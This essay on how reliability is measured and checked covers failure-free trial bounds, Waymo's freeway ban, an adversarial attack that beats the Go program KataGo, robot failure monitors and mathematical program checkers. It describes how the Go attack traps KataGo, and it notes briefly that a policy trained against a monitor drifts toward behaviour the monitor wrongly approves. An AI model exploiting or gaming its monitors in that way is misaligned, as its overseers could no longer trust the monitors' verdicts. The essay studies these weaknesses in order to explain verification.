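If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a mistake, so the record can't rule that rate out at 95% confidence.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Example |
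|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Assembling a whole shelf (Luo and colleagues) |
| 50 | 5.8% | Folding a box (Lei and colleagues) |
| 100 | 3.0% | Each of the 12 single tasks (Luo and colleagues) |
| 250 | 1.2% | Folding a towel (Lei and colleagues) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | All eight tasks together (Lei and colleagues) |

The last row gives a limit on the average over a particular mix of tasks, and one of those tasks could be much worse than average. To show that a robot fails less than once in a million attempts, researchers would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, the trials would take nearly a year of continuous work.

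The formula also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test, and this is often the bigger problem. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports on robots doing three household tasks with cameras in familiar and unfamiliar positions. A policy trained on several views succeeded in 80 of 90 trials with familiar camera positions and 48 of 90 with new ones. On one task, taking headphones off a stand, its successes fell from 25 to 5 out of 30. A training method designed to make the policy act consistently across views raised the total for new positions to 67 of 90.

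Lei and colleagues' policies held up better when conditions changed, but they too lost their perfect record. Without further training, they averaged 90% success across six changes, such as pouring water instead of nuts or pushing a block across a cluttered table. More trials with nuts would not have shown how well the robot could pour water.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars supply far more trials than any robotics laboratory can. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference over so many miles.

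Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to incidents in which cars drove through construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department as calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". A widely shared video also showed one car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then stopped its freeway rides in every city that had them, the second such halt of the year.

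The two findings are compatible. Suppose one trip in 10,000 encounters a confusing lane closure, and the car mishandles half of these closures. Only one trip in 20,000 goes wrong, which barely affects the average, but the failure rate that matters to the road workers behind the cones is 50%. The cars' mistakes are also less independent than human drivers' mistakes. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, so several may drive into it one after another.

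Waymo's response resembles the tennis player's cautious serve. The company could not immediately make its cars handle closures better, but it could keep them off the roads where the problem had appeared while they continued to carry passengers on city streets. Avoiding risky situations can provide reliability on demand without improving the skill, but someone has to know in advance which situations are risky. In this case, people learned this from the incidents.

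### Go programs and the worst case

A system's average failure rate weights each situation by how often it occurs, while its worst-case failure rate is the rate in the situation where it does worst. The two can differ greatly, and the difference matters most when an opponent chooses the situation.

The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any human. It combines a trained network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program trained to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to react. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to do this without a computer's help and won convincingly against several top programs.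 KataGo trained on an enormous number of games against itself, but those games evidently included too few positions of this kind.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. After further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo, the researchers' attacker won 65% of its games against that version. The developer then added positions from that attack, and the researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. The ring in this last attack was larger and more oblong than in the original.

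The defence had some effect, since the original attack won more often than this against an undefended KataGo. These results are from 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat. Still, each round of training fixed the known examples better than it fixed the underlying weakness. The T-shirt experiment with π∗0.6 was easier because no adversary was searching for new ways to make the system leave the collar facing down.

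Go also provides a direct test of whether extra effort on a single occasion improves reliability. KataGo can search for longer before a move, and this effort is measured in "visits", roughly the number of times the search examines a position. More search normally makes it play better. But the original attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, and the 56% result came at 65,536 visits, a high setting. This is probably because the search relies on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe in all of them, a longer search mostly repeats the same mistake.

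### Does looking harder help?

The same problem limits what extra computation can do for perception. The simplest method is to have a system read the same thing several times and average the results. Suppose a network reads a pressure gauge with a constant error *b* and a random error of typical size *σ* that is independent each time. The average of *n* readings then has a mean squared error of:

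*b*<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*

If *b* is 2 units and *σ* is 3, a single reading is typically off by about 3.6 units and the average of nine readings by about 2.2. Taking more readings never brings the network's typical error below 2 units, because averaging does not reduce the constant part, *b*.

Voting has a similar limit when the answer is a category, such as whether a lane is open or closed. If a model classifies a picture correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 97% of the time. If it classifies a harder picture correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on pictures it classifies well and less reliable on those it tends to get wrong, which are usually the more important ones.

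Computing each action more carefully has little visible effect in the robot results. Lei and colleagues' policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over ten steps, and the researchers also trained a faster version that uses one step. On the seven tasks where they tested both versions, both succeeded in every trial. The ten-step version took 45.6 seconds to fold a box, and the one-step version took 41.4. This is only weak evidence against extra computation, because the one-step version had no failures that more steps could have prevented. For safety, the researchers did not run the one-step version on the task of removing an orange from a juicer, because that version was more sensitive to noise. The additional steps may well matter for delicate movements like that.

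People seem to have the same difficulty with looking harder. Stanley and Krakauer observe that someone who looks at a table in good light can choose where to look but not what to see. Training can improve perception without deliberate effort. In one experiment they cite, people got better at detecting the direction of moving dots after practising on a version in which the movement was too faint for them to notice. Stanley and Krakauer do count wine tasting and radiology as skills, because the expert also has to weigh the evidence and decide.

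Choosing where to look can help a great deal because it brings in new information, so cropping an image can do more than rereading it. Luo and colleagues' system crops each camera image to the area that matters before shrinking it to 128 by 128 pixels. If a camera image is 1,280 pixels wide, shrinking all of it would reduce a slot 10 pixels across to a single pixel, while first cropping to a region 256 pixels wide would leave the slot five pixels across. People chose the crop in advance for this system, but some language models can now crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason about it.

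Longer written reasoning about an image is more limited. It can help a model draw conclusions from what it has already taken in, such as by counting the people in a photograph row by row, but it can't recover a detail that the network lost when it first encoded the image. If the model reasons from a misread digit, it will still reach the wrong answer, however long it reasons.

Measurement goes further than cropping because it replaces part of the skill with a procedure. A model asked which of two lines is longer can estimate by eye, or it can mark the ends of each line and have a program calculate the lengths. The calculation is exact, and anyone can repeat it. Finding the ends of the lines still takes perceptual skill, but it is a smaller task, and a person can check whether the marked points are in the right place.

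## Can a robot tell when its own action has failed?

A robot that fails to push a memory card into its slot can often try again, but only if something detects the failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and explains why detecting such failures is harder than checking mathematics or computer code. A program can read a written answer exactly, but a robot usually needs perceptual skill to judge from camera images whether the card is all the way in. Success can also be a matter of degree, since a robot may fold a towel completely but badly.

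Timing makes the problem worse because the best evidence usually comes at the end of an attempt, when it is too late to prevent a failure. A robot can't undo dropping a glass the way a person can correct a mistake in a sum. A verifier that works during the attempt has to judge from partial evidence, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

### Four kinds of verifier

Wan and colleagues group verifiers by where the judgement comes from.

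| Source of the judgement | What it takes in | What it returns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The robot at work, or a recording | A score, a preference between two attempts, or a takeover of the controls | People are slow and costly, and may disagree |
| Hand-written rules and proofs | Positions and speeds of the robot and objects | Pass or fail, or a margin | The positions are wrong, or the rule leaves out part of the task |
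| A separate trained model | Usually images and the instruction | A verdict or a progress score | The robot, task or camera view is unlike the training data |
| The policy's own signals | Planned actions, activations or predictions | A score for uncertainty or unfamiliarity | The failure looks normal to the policy |

Hand-written rules are the most like casting out nines. Suppose a rule requires a gripper to close within 25 cm of a table. If the gripper closes at 10 cm, a program can report that it passed with 15 cm to spare, and if it closes at 30 cm, that it failed by 5 cm. This is a true checker program, but it needs the positions of the gripper and the table. A simulator has the exact positions, but a real robot has to estimate them, often with a trained network, so simple tests of where an object ends up are mostly useful in simulation.

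An exact rule can also leave out something important. A robot that knocks over a jug while moving a cup will still pass a test that checks only the cup's final position. In benchmarks that test safety separately from success, policies that completed more tasks were no safer. Some systems use a language model to write the rules. One of them, Code-as-Monitor, tests whether the generated code runs but not whether it captures what the task requires. The check is therefore explicit, but its criterion comes from the model's trained skill.

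Wan and colleagues' title refers to a trade-off they found across all four groups. Verdicts that are easier to obtain and come earlier tend to be weaker evidence about the task. The policy's own signals take almost no effort to obtain, but they describe the policy rather than the task.

### Comparing successive plans

Many policies plan more movements than they carry out before planning again. A policy might plan 16 small movements, carry out eight, then take new camera images and plan another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period, so a monitor can compare them. If the old plan goes round an obstacle on the left and the new one goes round it on the right, the robot may be about to hit the obstacle.

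Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor that works this way:

1. Each time the policy plans, the monitor draws many possible plans from it instead of one. This matters because the policy starts from random numbers, and two single plans could differ by chance.
2. The monitor takes the part of these plans that overlaps with the previous set.
3. It calculates a statistical distance between the two sets, which is small if both contain the same mixture of options.
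4. It adds this distance to a running total and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The total can reveal a persistent jitter that would be too slight to notice in any single comparison.

This calculation is analytical in form because anyone can repeat it, but it tests whether the plans agree rather than whether the task succeeded. It can flag a success as a failure, since a robot may change its plan for a good reason, whereas casting out nines never rejects a correct product. It can also miss a failure when the robot sticks to a plan that puts the object in the wrong place. When simulated policies failed in this consistent way, Agia's plan comparison caught only 44% of the failures.

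Generating many plans also takes time. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the plan the robot is following with the next one. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. It also smooths the result over time, since robots often change plans once and still succeed.

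### Reading activations and predicting results

Seligmann and colleagues combine this comparison with a monitor that reads the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They use vision-language-action models, which are policies built on models that process both images and text. After training, they run the policy once through its training data and record the activations just before its final layer. During a new attempt, the monitor calculates how far the current activations, *f*, are from the average, *μ*:

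distance<sup>2</sup> = (*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*)

Here Σ describes how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. With one activation, the formula reduces to the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. A small change in a normally steady activation can therefore count for more than a large change in a variable one.

This method needs no examples of failure, and the combined monitor added only one millisecond to a 77-millisecond planning step in one policy and three to a 136-millisecond step in another. But it measures unfamiliarity, and a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation or fail in a familiar one. Seligmann and colleagues note that their system can fail to flag a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

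Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a small second network to recognise failure in the activations. They knew only whether each attempt had succeeded as a whole, so they trained the network to make its highest score in a failed attempt exceed its highest in a successful one. They also trained it to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in score in a failed attempt than before it. This avoided labelling every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, which would have taught the network that a correct grasp was a mistake if the robot later dropped the carrot. The network learned to raise alarms close to where the failure began.

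*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to warn of failure before the robot moves. One network scores the current camera image for signs of failure. Another predicts how the first network's representation of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed action, and the first network then scores that prediction. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

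Park and colleagues' detector and both networks in ReAP are trained skills used to check another trained skill. They may be more accurate than a comparison of plans, but they have no explicit criterion that a person could inspect.

### Watching the video

A vision-language model can judge a robot's attempt much as a person watching it would. Agia gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the images so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasoned in writing and then classified the attempt as fine or failing. In a simulated box-closing task, it classified every attempt as failing when it had only one image, but with video it classified 91% of the successful attempts as fine.

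GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, too slow to prevent a collision, so Agia used it mainly to detect robots that stall or drift away from the task. Agia used the plan comparison for erratic movements that need a quick response. Running both monitors raised the detection rate for the consistent failures from 44% to 93%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well such judgements carry over between robots and tasks. It uses 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, about three quarters of them natural rather than staged. Each of 13 detectors received the robot's instruction and the recording, and had to judge whether the robot had succeeded. The detectors were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it passes,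 so guessing scores 50%.

The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Detectors did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, and one scored 95% on a source of this kind. Detectors did badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 60% on the assembly tasks in the main comparison. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

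Five of the detectors had extra training to recognise robot failures, and all five did worse than the general models they were based on, though two only slightly. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so calling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

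The researchers also read the reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model in the test, and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases to be successes. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Harder cases may explain the difference, but too little reasoning evidently wasn't the main cause of the errors.

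Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 77.3% to 79.7% when it first chose the relevant part of the picture and then judged a crop of it. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. None of the detectors used force or sound, although four of the sources had recorded one or the other. A force sensor might show much more clearly than a camera whether a peg had reached the bottom of its hole.

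When failures are rare, a detector with a score of 77% can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures. It catches 77 of the 100 failures but also rejects 207 successes, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. About 97% of the attempts it passes are successes, compared with 90% of all attempts. That might be good enough for selecting training data, but the false alarms would be a nuisance if each one stopped a production line.

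### Setting the threshold

*Conformal prediction* uses past runs to set the score above which a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful runs and the monitor has recorded the highest score from each. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first. If we set the threshold at the highest of the 19 past scores, the chance of a false alarm in the next successful run is therefore at most 5%.

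More generally, with *n* past runs and a permitted false alarm rate of *δ*, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up.

With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. With ten runs, *k* would be 11, but there are only ten scores. The strictest limit that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia used 50 runs for each simulated task but only ten for a real one, which is too few to guarantee a 5% limit.

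The argument holds however good or bad the monitor is, even if it outputs random numbers. It limits false alarms (false rejections of good runs) but not missed failures (false acceptances). Limiting missed failures in the same way would also require a collection of failed runs.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the past runs and the new one come from the same pool and their order carries no information. A new task, a moved camera or different lighting can break this assumption, so the guarantee is weakest when conditions have changed, which is also when a robot is most likely to fail. Further training can break it too. Wan and colleagues point out that if engineers train a policy to get good scores from the monitor, the policy will shift towards behaviour that the monitor wrongly approves, and the old threshold will no longer give the stated rate.

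### How well the monitors work

The published results show how accurate these monitors are and how early they raise an alarm, but different groups measure both in different ways.

| Monitor | Test | Accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison (Agia) | Real robot pushing a chair | Caught 80% of failures, with 10% false alarms | 9.8 seconds |
| Plan comparison and GPT-4o (Agia) | Same | Caught 100% of failures, with 10% false alarms | 9.6 seconds |
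| Trained reader of activations (Park and colleagues) | Simulated household tasks, OpenVLA policy | 85% balanced accuracy on familiar tasks, 83% on new ones | Close to the start of the failure |
| Current image and predicted result (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated household tasks, OpenVLA policy | 77% balanced accuracy | 33% of the way through a failed run |

The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes. By the rule for perfect records, a system that catches ten failures out of ten could still miss about a quarter of failures in the long run. Agia first published these experiments in 2024 and describes the system as detecting failures while they happen rather than predicting them.

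Park and colleagues also tested their monitor on a real robot arm, where it scored between 91% and 97%. In simulation it scored 84%, compared with 71% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and took a thousandth of a second per step instead of 2.3 seconds. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the vision-language model, because a single "failure" verdict at any point counted against the whole run. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs, so a factory using such thresholds would interrupt about one good attempt in five.

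Liu and colleagues' results show that earlier warnings can come with much lower accuracy. Their monitor raised its alarm a third of the way through a failed run on average, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. Another monitor, FIPER, had a higher balanced accuracy, 81%, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through. With a different policy, π0, a method called Diff-DAgger raised alarms after only 16% of the run. A monitor can be that early by raising an alarm on almost everything, though, and Diff-DAgger's balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

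Small differences between the papers' scores mean little. On the same policy and benchmark, an older detector called SAFE-MLP scored 78% to 82% in Park and colleagues' tests but 69% in Liu and colleagues'. Agia's plan comparison was 96% accurate on Agia's simulated box-closing task, but in Park and colleagues' tests with π0 it scored 62% on familiar tasks and 49% on new ones. A monitor evidently needs to be tested on the policy and tasks it will be used for.

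### Choosing another action or asking for help

A verifier can also judge actions before the robot takes them. Wan and colleagues describe RoboMonkey, which samples several actions from a policy, adds slightly altered versions, scores them all with a trained vision-language verifier and carries out the highest-scoring one. The error in the chosen action fell steadily as the number of samples grew. RoVer also adds a separate verifier without retraining the policy. V-GPS ranks actions with a network trained on recorded attempts to predict expected future reward.

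MG-Select needs no separate verifier in its basic form. It hides the instruction and the robot's state from the policy, measures how much the probability of each action changes, and chooses the action that depends most on the hidden information. An action that is just as likely without that information may only be the policy's default.

In all four systems, a trained network judges the actions, though a simple program can pick the one with the highest score. Sampling more actions makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one sampled action in 100 is a bad one that the verifier scores above every good one. The chance of choosing such an action is about 5% with five samples and about 63% with 100.

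If no option is clearly best, the robot can ask a person. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to list plausible actions and asks for help if the list contains more than one. This helps when an instruction is ambiguous, such as "pick up the bowl" when there are two bowls, but not when a glass is already slipping, because the person won't have time to answer.

### Stopping with a proof

Stopping is often the simplest response to an alarm, but it is only safe if the robot can stop in time. An engineer can calculate this without knowing how the policy works. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*, while the person's hand approaches at a speed of at most *u*. The arm needs a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* to stop. Ignoring any delay before braking, it will stop before contact if

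gap > *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* + *uv*/*a*

If a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of more than 50 cm to stop before meeting a hand that approaches at 2 metres per second. A checker program can test the gap before every movement and brake if it is too small. Wan and colleagues describe a full version of this idea by Thumm and Althoff, who trained a simulated arm to work beside recorded human movements. The arm could take an action only if it could still stop before the person could come within its range.

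*Reachability-based trajectory design* applies similar reasoning to whole plans. Before the robot starts work, a program calculates everywhere the robot could go during each of a family of movements, allowing for imperfect control. Every movement ends with the robot braking to a stop. During the work, the planner can choose only movements whose possible positions avoid all known obstacles. If it can't find one, the robot finishes the last approved movement and stops safely. As long as the assumptions hold, the check rejects any unsafe movement the policy proposes.

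These checks are fully analytical because they test an explicit criterion by steps that anyone can repeat. But they test whether a movement is safe, not whether it succeeds, so a robot that never moves will pass. They also sometimes reject safe movements because they allow for every possible position.

Some controllers with a safety theorem have less assurance than this. Wan and colleagues discuss a filter, built by So and colleagues, that overrides any command that would take a robot out of a safe region. The filter's theorem applies to an exact mathematical function, but in practice a neural network approximates that function, and So and colleagues did not verify the approximation in their experiments.

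Even an exact proof depends on the locations of obstacles, which often come from a trained network. If the network misses a person's hand, the program will wrongly conclude that the way is clear, even though its calculations are correct. One method in the survey adds an allowance for such errors, but the allowance is sufficient only with high probability, and only in conditions close to the network's training data.

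## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Checking whether a robot arm can still brake in time takes one line of arithmetic, while training the arm to do its job takes hours of practice. Not every task is so much easier to check than to do. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied which tasks are easier to check, partly by designing *program checkers*, which test a program's individual outputs.

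Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, started the theory. A checker looks at a program's output on one input, and it can also run the program on other inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's definition, which sets two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.
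- If the program's output on this input is wrong, the checker rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.

The user chooses *k*, and setting it to 20 keeps the chance of either mistake below one in a million. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the definition permits either verdict.

The first condition is a form of *completeness*, meaning that correct work passes. The second is *soundness*, meaning that wrong answers fail. Soundness is stricter than a low false acceptance rate because it must hold for every possible wrong output, not just the mistakes a particular solver tends to make. Casting out nines is complete but not sound, because it always accepts the wrong answer 9,761 for 347 × 28.

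A checker could meet both conditions by solving the problem again with a correct program. Kompella and Adleman call this the trivial checker and require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Collberg and Proebsting (2000), in *AlgoVista*, connect this requirement with independence, since a checker much faster than the solver must use a different method and is therefore less likely to contain the same mistake.

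### Testing, proving and checking

The two older ways to gain confidence in a program are testing and proof, and both concern the program as a whole. Testers run it on inputs with known answers, which can reveal bugs but can't rule them out. One version of the Pentium chip got some divisions wrong because its lookup table was incomplete, and testing missed this. A proof covers every input, but it is often about the algorithm, and a programmer can still make a mistake when coding it.

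McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, give an example from LEDA, a popular library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decides whether a given network of points and lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. The algorithm was well known to be correct, and the program had passed tests on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. The developers took some days to find the bug.

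A checker could have caught that wrong answer, though it would have given them no general assurance about the program. It would also catch errors from faulty hardware. Because a checker needs only the program's outputs, it works just as well on a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Some checks are very simple. Version 4.2 of the mathematics program Mathematica could return 2 when asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2. Substituting 2 into the equation *x* = 1 shows the error.

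### Freivalds' check

The classic example of a fast check is checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, so multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the obvious way takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product that is much faster than recomputing it.

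Suppose a program multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry is wrong and should be 50. Freivalds' check works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector *r*, a list of *n* numbers that are each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by *r*, and then multiply A by the result, to get A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. Accept C if the two results are the same, and otherwise reject it.

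A correct product always passes, because A(B*r*) equals (AB)*r*. With *r* = (1, 1), B*r* is (11, 15) and A(B*r*) is (41, 93), but C*r* is (41, 94), so the check rejects C. In this small case we can try all four vectors:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
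| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

At most half the possible vectors miss the error, whatever the size of the matrices. UC Riverside's *FreivaldsTrick* has the simplest explanation. Suppose C has an error in column *j* of some row. We can pair the possible vectors that differ only in their *j*th number. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between C*r* and A(B*r*) in that row by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both vectors in a pair. At least one of them therefore reveals the error.

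If the checker draws 20 vectors independently, the chance that all of them miss the error is at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or one in 1,048,576. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, point out that the work grows only in proportion to the number of vectors, while the chance of a miss halves with each one. The checker can also draw each entry of *r* from more than two numbers. If each entry is a random whole number from 0 to 99, at most one of the 100 choices for the *j*th entry can hide the error, so three vectors reduce the chance of a miss to at most one in a million.

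The checker has to choose its vectors at random. If it always used (1, 1), it would compare only row totals and miss errors that cancel out within a row, such as 42 and 51 in place of 43 and 50. With random vectors, the bound holds for every wrong product, as long as the checker draws the vectors after the solver has answered.

Random choice can repair casting out nines in the same way. Instead of always dividing by nine, the checker divides by a randomly chosen prime and compares the remainders, so a clerk's swapped digits would no longer get through every time. McConnell and colleagues prove that if none of the three numbers has more than about 315,000 digits, and the checker picks a prime below about 8.8 trillion, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing.

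Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is 3 million for each vector and 60 million for 20, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the standard method. For 2 × 2 matrices, checking with 20 vectors takes longer than recomputing. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap but do not close it. *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022) lists Strassen's method, whose steps grow roughly as *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and a record of about *n*<sup>2.373</sup>. The check also stays simple whichever method the solver uses. Efficient code can be complicated and therefore more likely to have bugs, as UC Davis' *Lecture 10* points out using Strassen's method as an example.

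### Answers that come with a certificate

After the LEDA bug, LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, decided that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check. A *certifying algorithm* does this by returning a certificate with each answer.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a good example. Suppose a program says that the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462 is 21. It is easy to confirm that 21 divides both, but so does 7, and this alone doesn't show that nothing larger would. A certifying version of Euclid's ancient algorithm also returns the numbers 7 and −3, because

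7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21.

Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. If the program had answered 7, it could not have produced a certificate, because every such combination of 462 and 1,071 is a multiple of 21.

For the network problem, a drawing without crossings certifies a "yes". To certify a "no", the program points to a part of the network that has the same structure as one of two small networks that can't be drawn without crossings. One has five points, each joined to all the others, and the other has three houses, each joined to the same three wells. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of these, so every correct "no" can be certified this way. Users don't need to understand his proof to trust a particular "no", only the much easier proof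 that the two small networks can't be drawn without crossings.

Checkers of this kind are often short. In LEDA, the program for the network problem has 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. Another program, which finds the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network, has 280 lines and its checker has 26. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the same scheme to tools that look for errors in other software. The solver can be arbitrarily complicated, and could even be a trained model, because the user only has to trust the checker.

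Without a certificate, a yes-or-no answer can't be much easier to check than to find, because anyone with a fast, reliable checker for bare answers could try "yes" and then "no" and keep whichever it accepted, as with He and colleagues' one-pass verifiers. McConnell and colleagues make this argument for any small set of possible answers.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

Some programs return an answer without a certificate and are right on most inputs but not all. For certain problems, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to turn such a program into one that is almost certainly right on every input. Warmbrand (2003) explains the method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

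Suppose a program multiplies numbers below 1,000 and is wrong for at most one pair in 16. We want 347 × 28, but that may be one of the pairs it gets wrong. Instead of asking for it directly, we can do the following:

1. Split each number into two parts by choosing the first part at random from 0 to 999. The second part makes up the difference, wrapping round at 1,000 as a clock does at 12. For example, 347 = 120 + 227 and 28 = 519 + 509 − 1,000.
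2. Run the program on the four pairs of parts: 120 × 519, 120 × 509, 227 × 519 and 227 × 509.
3. Add the results, which gives 356,716, and subtract 347 × 1,000 to allow for the wrapping. This leaves 9,716.
4. Repeat with new random parts and take the most common answer.

Each of the four pairs, on its own, is equally likely to be any pair of numbers in the range. The program therefore gets each product wrong with probability at most 1/16, so all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, 166 rounds reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million.

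This is much more powerful than ordinary voting, in which every vote is on the same difficult question. Here the program answers a fresh set of typical questions each time, so it doesn't matter how badly it does on the original one.

The method works only if the problem has an algebraic structure that Warmbrand calls *random self-reducibility*. The answer for any input must be easy to calculate from the answers for several other inputs, each of which is random on its own. Multiplication has this property because (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) = *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd*. Finding remainders, raising numbers to powers in modular arithmetic and multiplying polynomials over a finite field have it too. Naming the capitals of countries does not, since nobody can work out the capital of France from the capitals of randomly chosen countries. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) describes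 earlier checkers and correctors in general as relying on special properties of particular functions.

The same structure can be used to check whether the program is right often enough for its errors to be corrected. A *self-tester* runs the program on random inputs and checks whether the outputs are consistent with each other, so unlike an ordinary test, it needs no known answers. For example, if a program finds remainders on division by *R*, its results for two numbers should add up to its result for their sum, apart from multiples of *R*.

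Testing consistency is not enough, because a program that always returned 0 would pass (0 + 0 = 0). The self-tester therefore also tests whether adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder, which that program would fail. Warmbrand's tester for multiplication very probably passes a program that is wrong on at most one input in 864, and very probably fails one that is wrong on at least one in 16, but it guarantees nothing for error rates in between.

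Kompella and Adleman combine self-testing with checking for programs that find the remainder when *a*<sup>*b*</sup> is divided by *m*, a calculation used in RSA encryption. Their checker first tests whether the program is usually right. It then picks a random number *f* and tests whether the program's results satisfy *a*<sup>*b*</sup> × *a*<sup>*f*</sup> = *a*<sup>*b*+*f*</sup>. The number of multiplications in the best known method for the calculation is proportional to the number of digits in *b*, while the checker's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

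### Tasks without an easy check

It is often easy to check that a problem has a solution, because the solution itself is a certificate. Showing that no solution exists can be much harder, though some problems have short certificates for this too. For example, the equations *x* + *y* = 3 and 2*x* + 2*y* = 7 have no solution, because doubling the first and subtracting it from the second gives 0 = 1. Every unsolvable set of linear equations has a certificate of this kind.

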